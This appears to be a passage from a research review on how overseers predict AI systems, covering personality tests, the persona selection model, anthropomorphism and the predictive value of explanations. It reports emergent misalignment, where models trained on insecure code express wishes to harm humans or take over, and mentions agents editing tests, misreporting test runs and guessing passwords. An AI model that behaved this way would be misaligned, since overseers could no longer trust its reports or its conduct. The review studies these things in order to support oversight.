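Researchers have tested whether character traits predict the behaviour of language models by giving the models personality tests that psychologists give to people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-control and five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then compared the answers with the models' behaviour in several tasks. In one task, the models turned over cards for points at the risk of a penalty, and in another they answered a moral dilemma again after hearing that the user disagreed. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

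Han and colleagues found that about 24% of the links between a model's self-reported trait and its behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction known from research on people, when chance would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links ran in the human direction, the only result clearly above chance. Han and colleagues also prompted models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but there was little consistent change in how often they gave in to the user.

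A model could have stable traits that relate to behaviour differently from human ones, so this is not proof that models have none. The study also left out reasoning models, and its newest models are now old. However, a later study found a basic fault in the questionnaires themselves. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 personality and risk measures and compared the results with large human samples. They described each answer as

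answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the middle of the scale and θ is the trait. The sign k is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its opposite, such as "I keep my cool". The last term before the noise, b, is a bias towards one end of the scale whatever the statement says. If F is the average answer to the first kind of statement and R the average answer to the second, then

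θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who averages 4 on statements about worrying and 2 on statements about keeping cool has a trait score of 4 for anxiety and no bias. A model that answers 4 to every statement has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only the statements about worrying would score them as equally anxious.

The two averages were negatively correlated in people, at −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, but positively correlated in the models, at 0.61 to 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. Five models gave the same answer to every statement.

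The models looked very consistent on measures in which nearly all the statements pointed the same way, but their consistency almost disappeared on balanced measures. Choice tasks had the same problem as questionnaires. If option B is always the risky one, a model that tends to pick B looks like a risk-taker. The proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were about half as biased as the open ones, but still more than twice as biased as the average person.

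Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack dispositions, since statements such as "I like to go to parties" may not suit a model. Their results still mean that an overseer should not rely on a model's description of its own character. Asking about a particular case seems to work better. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the probabilities that capable models stated were good predictors of their decisions about the same patient or player.

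### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recommends thinking of an AI assistant as a character with traits. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting the next line of a story requires representing what the people in it want, believe and are like. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself, but no stranger to attribute them to the Assistant than to a character in a novel.

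Developers can also use the model to predict the effects of training. If they train the Assistant to give a particular response to a prompt, they should expect it to become more like the sort of character who would respond that way to that prompt.

The main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples contained only code. On the persona selection model, this happens because a person who secretly puts security holes into someone else's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

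The broad misalignment depends on how the insecure code is presented, not only on the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. It also disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. These results fit the rule that people broke when they judged the Castro essays. A request for insecure code explains why the model wrote it, so the code is no longer evidence of a bad character.

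Experiments that alter networks' internal activity support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present before the harmful training. Blocking the pattern during that training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) likewise raised and lowered misalignment in four models by adjusting single features linked to traits such as sarcasm and manipulation. This evidence is stronger than a correlation because the experimenters changed the features themselves.

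Good conduct can spread in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found that training models on only two areas of safety (harassment and illegal acts) also made them safer in areas the training data left out. The size of this effect depended on the ethical outlook behind the training.

Other results are harder to explain by assuming that a model has a single, consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of bad conduct, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Vetter and colleagues found that training on harmful texts written by people did not reliably cause broad misalignment, while training on questions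 and answers generated from the same texts did. The content of the training data is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will become broadly misaligned.

Even when a character-trait model is right, its predictions can be vague. Training on wrong medical answers might favour a malicious character or a sarcastic one, and the two would behave differently in a coding job. Traits also predict average behaviour better than single acts, as they do in people. For example, an AI model with a misalignment rate of 27.7% still behaves acceptably most of the time.

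The persona selection model is also hard to refute. Language models have made mistakes that no competent person would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. On this view, the Assistant's intentions are human-like, but the network may not be capable enough to carry them out. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic. But an overseer often can't tell whether a strange action came from the character or from the network's failure to portray it, and so can defend almost any theory of the character by blaming the network.

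Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the model covers. At one extreme, the network only runs the simulation and all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while this serves them. In a case between these, a developer trains a system to keep users engaged, and the network might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement although none of its characters wanted it, and an overseer who understood every character would still not predict this.

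One experiment shows that post-training affects more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message, in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one it avoids. When asked to continue the message, the model wrote that the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many such prompts, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

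Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an impression from working with the models, and they had not measured it.

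## Predicting a machine as if it were a person

An overseer who thinks of an AI system as a character with traits is assuming that it resembles a person. That assumption can fail in three ways: the system may not choose as most people would, it may not choose as the overseer would, and it may not be good and bad at the same things as people. If a model does not share money as people usually do, overseers who expect it to will all be wrong in the same direction. Overseers who instead expect it to share as they would themselves will disagree with one another, because some are more generous than others. An overseer who predicts a model's choices perfectly may still trust it with a task that is easy for people but that the model cannot do.

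### Why people see machines as human

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) describes anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to nonhuman things. People do this much more in some situations than in others, and Epley and colleagues explain the variation by three conditions.

People anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says that people can view the world only through a human lens, and that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make them think of human traits. People also anthropomorphise more when they want to understand, predict and control what is around them, which *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* calls effectance motivation. The third factor is a lack of social connection to other people.

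The first two conditions fit an overseer of a new AI system very well. The system writes fluent sentences, and the overseer, who knows far more about people than about networks, must predict what it will do. If the theory is right, overseers will rely on their knowledge of people most when a system is new, which is when they have the least evidence about whether that knowledge applies. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, add that people who see an agent as human-like are more willing to hold it accountable for its actions, which could make overseers quicker to blame an agent for a failure it did not cause.

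The theory covers when people see a machine as human. Testing whether this makes their predictions wrong requires comparing those predictions with what the machine does.

### Expecting a machine to choose as people do

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) made this comparison using choices about money. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States first made nine choices for themselves about betting, waiting for a later payment, sharing with a stranger and playing games against other participants. The choices involved tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a busy human user in the same nine problems and one new one. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions but did not know which model it was. Each prediction within 10% of the model's average choice earned 100 tokens.

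He and colleagues measured the predictions by relative prediction accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

Here X is people's average choice for themselves, P is their average prediction for the model, and Y is the model's average choice. The result is 1 if the predictions match the model, 0 if they match people's own choices, and 0.5 if they lie equally far from both. In one problem, people could give away some of 100 tokens, and the recipient got two tokens for each one given. They gave 28.92 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32.61, but it gave 64.02:

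accuracy = 1 − 31.41 / (31.41 + 3.69) = 0.105

The table shows this problem and six of the others.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the stake | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times the stake | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.161 |
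| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.145 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 |

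On all nine problems that people had faced themselves, relative accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so their predictions about the model were always much closer to what people do than to what the model does.

The measure ignores whether people adjusted their predictions in the right direction. In the first row of the table, people thought GPT-4o would bet more than they themselves did, but it bet far less. Their adjustment made the prediction worse, yet the formula still gives 0.154. In the other eight problems, they adjusted in the right direction, but by at most about a fifth of the necessary amount.

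People's predictions would have been more accurate for some other models. When He and colleagues gave four models 100 tokens to share, GPT-4o gave away 49, GPT-4o mini 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. People predicted 32 on average, which was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini. Over the nine problems, the average prediction was closer to the model's behaviour than to people's in 5 of 18 comparisons with the two smaller models, and in none of 18 with the two larger ones. The models differed so much that nobody could predict what "an AI" would give away without knowing which one. All four models are now old, and He and colleagues accept that later ones may come closer to what people expect.

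### Expecting a machine to share one's own tastes

The participants' predictions also varied a good deal, and people who gave more themselves expected the model to give more. He and colleagues measured this by the slope of a line relating each person's prediction to their own choice. The slope would be 0 if predictions were unrelated to people's own choices and 1 if they rose token for token with those choices. It was between 0.35 and 0.49 in eight problems and 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma.

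He and colleagues combine this self-projection with the more general error in one formula:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (model's choice − average human choice)

The slope gives ρ, and relative accuracy gives r. An observer with perfect beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. For gifts that the experimenters doubled, ρ was 0.493 and r was 0.105. With these values, the formula implies that someone who would give 50 tokens expects the model to give about 43, and someone who would give nothing expects about 18. Both expectations are far below the real figure of 64.

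People gave different predictions of the same number, so most of them must have been wrong whatever the model did. He and colleagues therefore think that self-projection may continue with future models, even if those models behave more like the average person. A group of overseers could remove much of this error by averaging their forecasts, because in the formula generous and stingy predictors cancel out. Averaging would not correct their shared belief that the model behaves like people.

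Participants may have just remembered their own answers and repeated them. The tenth problem, sharing 200 tokens, tested this possibility because nobody had faced it before. People's gifts in the other sharing problems accounted for 10% to 18% of the variation in their predictions, while their bets accounted for less than 4%. They seem to have based their predictions on their own generosity, not just on remembered answers.

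People project themselves onto each other about as much as they project themselves onto the model. In September 2025, another 300 people made the same choices and predicted the average choices of other participants. Slopes for the model were on average 0.87 times those for people. But the predictions about people were much more accurate. For doubled gifts, the average prediction was 24.52 and the average gift was 20.66. When people predict a group's average choice from their own choices, their predictions average out to about the right answer because they belong to the group, but the same habit misleads them when they predict the choices of something outside it.

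People who used AI at least two days a week, or paid for it, predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than others did. Heavy users projected themselves onto it slightly less than others, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and people who had used text chatbots projected themselves slightly more than those who hadn't. This is limited evidence about overseers, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails never finds out how it would share money with a stranger, whereas an overseer can write down a forecast, run the agent and see the result.

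### When a better model leaves its user worse off

Such errors matter most when people decide what to delegate to a model. He and colleagues analyse a user who must decide, for example, how much to give to a charity without knowing whether it is effective. The user can make a default choice, pay to investigate, or delegate to a model. The loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the right one.

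Suppose the default choice loses 1 on average, and the model always misses the right choice by a distance b, so delegating loses b². The user notices only half of the model's bias (r = 0.5) and so believes delegating loses (b/2)².

| | Model misses by 2.1 | Model misses by 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the user expects from delegating | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Real loss from delegating | 4.41 | 3.61 |

The user rejects the first model because the default choice looks better. The second model matches the user's wishes more closely in every case, and the user delegates to it whenever investigating would mean a loss of more than 0.90. The user then loses 3.61, but could have kept the loss to 1 or less. A user with correct beliefs would have rejected both models, so the improvement would not have left them worse off.

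Self-projection leads to a similar result. Suppose a model makes the ideal choice for the average user, and one user's ideal choice differs from it by 1.9. With ρ = 0.5, this user expects to lose 0.90 by delegating but actually loses 3.61. A user whose ideal choice differs by 2.1 does not delegate, and ends up better off than the first user even though the model suits them less.

These results describe a simplified user, and nobody in the experiment delegated anything. They still give overseers a reason to be careful when an AI system improves from plainly unsuitable for a job to nearly suitable, because nobody would have given it the job before.

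### Expecting a machine to be more rational than people

Some people expect a machine to behave in the opposite way to an ordinary human. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied a guessing game called a beauty contest. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a target of two-thirds of the average wins £3. The target cannot be above 67, so it makes no sense to choose a higher number. If nobody does, the target cannot be above 44, and the same reasoning can be repeated until only zero is left. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other therefore all choose zero.

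In April 2024, 72 students in Edinburgh played the game against two other students and then against the language models ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Their average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The share who chose zero was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six said the models could work out the rational answer, and four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

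In fact, both models chose 50. The students who had misjudged them still won, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50. If one player chooses zero and the others choose 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, so zero is closest. A student who learned only that zero had won might have concluded that the models had reasoned their way to zero.

The evidence for the shift is fairly weak. The students always played against people first, and may have learned about the game in the meantime. Without the session that began with the three-player game, the difference between the averages was no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros was only close to significant.

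The online participants in He and colleagues' experiment expected GPT-4o to be hardly more rational than they were. They chose 50.65 on average in a similar guessing game and predicted 48.57 for GPT-4o, which chose 24.13. They therefore underestimated a newer model, whereas some of the Edinburgh students had overestimated two older ones. The students mostly came from quantitative subjects, and those who could solve a simpler two-player version were the most likely to choose zero against the models. These students too may have been projecting their own reasoning onto the models.

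### Abilities that do not go together

When a task has a right answer, an overseer wants to know whether the system can do it. A simple causal model works fairly well for people. A person's hidden ability affects every answer they give, and each question has a difficulty. The chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. School tests rely on models of this kind, which statisticians call item response theory.

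An observer with this model learns more from a mistake on an easy question than from one on a hard question. Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 80% and 20%. After a mistake on a hard question, the probability that the pupil is strong is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. After a mistake on an easy one, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%. This reasoning is sound for pupils, but it is sound for a machine only if the questions that are easy for pupils are also easy for the machine.

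Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect an AI to find the same problems hard as humans do. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, and failed problems that people find easy about as often as ones they find hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict its answers. For each additional percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, the predicted chance that ChatGPT would get it right fell by 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.65 among 222 other participants who predicted a human's answers. So people relied on human difficulty about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, although it was almost no help in predicting ChatGPT's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard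 one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

Believing in a single ability can also make people delegate too many or too few tasks to an AI. In another experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI system, and saw each result. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, 72% are solved if the AI gets only the hard ones, and 66% if it gets them all. Someone who believes in a single ability and sees the AI do far better on hard problems will conclude that it is also better on easy ones.

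Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the system seemed. For half of the participants, it had a name, typed out its answers and was described as the one doing things. For the others, it was a "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group gave it all the work, compared with 15% of the second, while 55% of the first group and 73% of the second chose the best division of work. An organisation could try the same easy change in how it presents a system to its overseers, although the experiment covered only mathematics problems and a system with fixed success rates.

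People can also reject a good system because its mistakes look stupid. Dewey is a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, and most of its answers were very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. These answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were not. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on brands of baby food. Confidence in Dewey fell 80% further among parents who saw the less human mistakes. When offered a link to Dewey or to some articles, 39% of these parents chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others.

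However, people seem to expect a machine's abilities to go together even more closely than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Those who got no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than they did, and another person to score 0.8 more.

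The other participants learned the real scores after every set. The researchers had matched the AI systems and the human partners so that both were strong and weak on the same topics. Participants still assumed that an AI system's scores on different topics were much more closely related than a person's. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and had not learned which topics each system was good at.

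Kelly and colleagues also found that people's views of their own performance influenced their estimates for an AI less than their estimates for another person. This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found that people projected themselves onto the model about as much as onto other people. The difference between the tasks may explain this. People know that a computer can store facts they have never learned, so their own ignorance is poor evidence of what it stores. They have less idea what a computer would do with 100 tokens, and may have no better guide than their own preferences.

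### The human generalisation function

People who have seen a model answer one question often change their minds about how it will do on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these changes the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and gives the person's belief about whether the model will answer the second question correctly.

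To measure how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another, researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, arithmetic and tests of reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, should not affect what they expect in arithmetic. A statistical model could predict fairly well from the text of the questions which pairs would change people's minds, with a concordance of 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. People therefore generalise in regular ways. The same statistical model suggests that they revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

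A model can do at least as well as another on every question and still make more errors in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user tries both, correctly decides that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly decides that the second can do all three. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the first model 100 questions and gets no errors, but gives the second model 300 questions and gets 100 errors.

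Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. They scored how well each model's answers matched what people would expect after seeing one earlier answer. For a user who needs only a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who needs a 99% chance, and so weights misplaced belief in a wrong answer 99 times as heavily, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while a small model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. That gap is small, and the scores relied on statistical predictions of participants' beliefs, so the ranking is not very certain. Individual cases are clearer. Llama 2 correctly tracked players changing positions in a football match, which led people to expect a correct answer to an almost identical question, but it got that question wrong.

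AI models' uneven abilities have also harmed professional work. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4, which did well on some tasks and badly on others that seemed similar. They coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for this pattern. According to He and colleagues, the consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on tasks that GPT-4 did badly.

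All these findings about ability come from models of 2024 or earlier. Current models can answer far more of the questions, so the specific weaknesses and success rates are out of date. The findings about people could hold for longer, because they concern how people reason from one answer to the next. But Vafa and colleagues expect this reasoning to change as people get to know language models better, and suggest measuring it repeatedly.

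Predicting a coding agent as if it were a person is most dangerous after the agent has done something impressive. An overseer who has watched it find a subtle fault in a large program may stop checking whether it ran the tests it reported running. A programmer who can find such a fault can certainly run tests and report them accurately, but an overseer needs separate evidence that an agent does each of these things.

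### What people think a model knows

People also have to judge whether a single answer is right, and a model's writing helps them less with this than they think. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, meaning the probability that the network gave to its answer. Participants saw a question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most of them didn't know enough to check it themselves.

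People overestimated how often GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions correctly. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time, which is little better than guessing, while the models' internal probabilities did so about 75% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that did not reach the reader.

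Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. A full, fluent answer from a person may be a reasonable sign of knowledge, because someone who doesn't know the subject will struggle to produce one. But a language model can produce such an answer with or without that knowledge.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording of the explanations. Those that began with "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and those that began with "I am sure" raised it. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the network's internal probability, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The participants' own final answers did not improve. Knowing that a model is probably wrong does not help much if one doesn't know the right answer, but it could be very useful to an overseer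 who can send the work to somebody else.

This remedy needs a network whose internal confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, and would work less well with a model's stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that recent commercial models are still overconfident on average, as people are. Of 100 answers that a model labels "90% sure", an overseer should expect fewer than 90 to be right, and needs the model's past record to know how many fewer.

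### When people are a sensible guide

Projection may still be the best that an observer can do with an unfamiliar model. Language models learn from what people write, and if the persona selection model is right, post-training then picks out a human-like character, so some resemblance is likely. Dreyfuss and Raux describe projection as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

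They derive it by considering an observer who has only a vague idea of what is difficult for the machine and combines this with what is difficult for people. The vaguer the idea, the larger λ should be. On this account, projection is a reasonable response to ignorance and should fade as the observer learns. The evidence that it fades is weak. Experienced users in He and colleagues' study did no better than others, and after 60 decisions with feedback, many people still gave an AI system the wrong share of the work.

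Whether projection beats other simple guesses depends on the model. Suppose a forecaster puts He and colleagues' nine problems on a common scale from 0 to 100 and always predicts that the model will choose what the average person chose. For GPT-4o, these predictions miss by 27.6 points on average, which is worse than the 20.5 points from always predicting 50. For GPT-4o mini, they miss by 13.6 points, which is better than the 20.6 from always predicting 50. Nine problems are too few for a general rule, especially as four of them are about sharing, where an even split is an obvious choice. But the two models came from the same company, and a forecaster could not have told from their fluent, human-sounding answers which one chose more like people do.

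Models are trained on human text, which records what people say one should do as well as what they do, and developers reward some kinds of conduct over others. This may help explain why GPT-4o gave away nearly half of its user's 100 tokens, which many people would call fair but the average participant did not do. Projection is likely to fail more badly where training has rewarded something that people rarely do, as it did with the Claude models that learned to guess passwords.

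An overseer can test how far to rely on projection before the agent does real work. They can write down what a careful colleague would do in a few dozen situations like the ones the agent will meet, run the agent in them, and count how often it does the same. The result applies only to that model and that kind of work, so the overseer has to repeat the test when either changes.

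## Explanations as aids to prediction

Overseers who don't want to assume that an agent resembles a person can ask for an explanation of its behaviour. The explanation may come from the agent, from another language model, or from a tool that interprets the network's internal activity. A good explanation could replace many trial runs. For example, an overseer who learns that an agent edits a test only when the test contradicts the task description can predict whether it will edit a new test. But people may find an explanation clear and convincing and still predict the agent's behaviour no better than before.

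### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

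Rozenblit and Keil gave the name "illusion of explanatory depth" to people's feeling that they understand complex things with "far greater precision, coherence, and depth than they really do" (quoted in *Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods*). People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

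One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A programmer who has used a coding agent successfully for months could easily make this mistake. People may also mistake what they could look up for what they already know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

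Writing an explanation of how a zip works exposes the gap in a person's understanding, because experts know how a zip works and can check the explanation. Nobody can check an overseer's explanation of a coding agent in the same way, but the overseer can check whether it leads to correct predictions.

### A test for explanations

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a measure for language models called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer given an explanation can predict a model's output on altered inputs. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the explanation has given the reader a correct picture of the model, even though penguins cannot fly.

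To measure it, Chen and colleagues had language models write about ten altered questions for each explanation. Human readers then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Questions for which it implied no answer dropped out. The rest gave two measures:

precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

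If an explanation implies answers to eight of ten questions and the model gives six of those answers, the explanation's precision is 75%. An explanation could achieve perfect precision by covering only near-copies of the original question, so a second measure, generality, is needed to capture how varied the covered questions are. In practice, the two measures were almost unrelated.

Precision is different from plausibility, which is how correct and coherent people find an explanation. GPT-4's explanation for why it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca was that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. This sounds sensible, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there. Across many explanations, precision and plausibility correlated at only 0.012. Noisy ratings don't account for this, since different people's plausibility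 ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A full list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but no use to a human reader, while a false account may predict well on the inputs somebody happened to test. An explanation can also help people predict undesirable behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor rule, but an overseer who knew it could tell exactly which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would accept.

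In the main experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions that required combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made models argue for answers they had not chosen, so the measure can detect bad explanations. But nobody predicted the answers without an explanation, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Readers might have done nearly as well from the original answer alone.

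### People with and without explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They altered 50 of these yes-or-no questions in seven ways each. Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to an altered version. They then made the same kind of prediction with GPT-4's explanation also shown. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

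| How the question changed | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Made a word such as "all" or "some" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption behind the question | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by a language model (average of three) | 53% | 53% |

Overall, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this rise may have come from familiarity with the task, because the explanations always came second. Still, the explanations seem to have increased people's feeling of understanding much more than their ability to predict. The longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study had much the same effect.

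The volunteers also wrote down their reasons, which suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned that a national programme provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. A volunteer applied the eligibility condition to a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch and concluded that few are. Explanations added little when the altered question was almost the same as the original, since people already expected the same answer, or when the change concerned something the explanation had not covered. One volunteer read that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align" and could not predict the model's answer once a condition had changed.

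Some explanations made people's predictions worse. For example, one compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The comparison was convincing but did not determine the model's next answer.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models acting as judges, the usual term in such studies for models that stand in for human predictors. The explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. These gains can't be compared directly with the human gain of 0.02, because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

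Much of the judges' gain came from making predictions more often. On one set of questions, the weaker judge made a prediction in 57% of cases without explanations and 91% with them. When it predicted, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. Its overall score rose by 33 points, but if it had flipped a coin whenever it declined to predict, the expected rise would have been about 16 points, which is still well above the human improvement.

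### How much of the gain comes from the explanation

A rise from 60% to 65% and a rise from 90% to 95% are both gains of five points, but the second removes half of the remaining errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

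If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The gain is 100% if every prediction made with the explanations is correct, and negative if the explanations lower accuracy.

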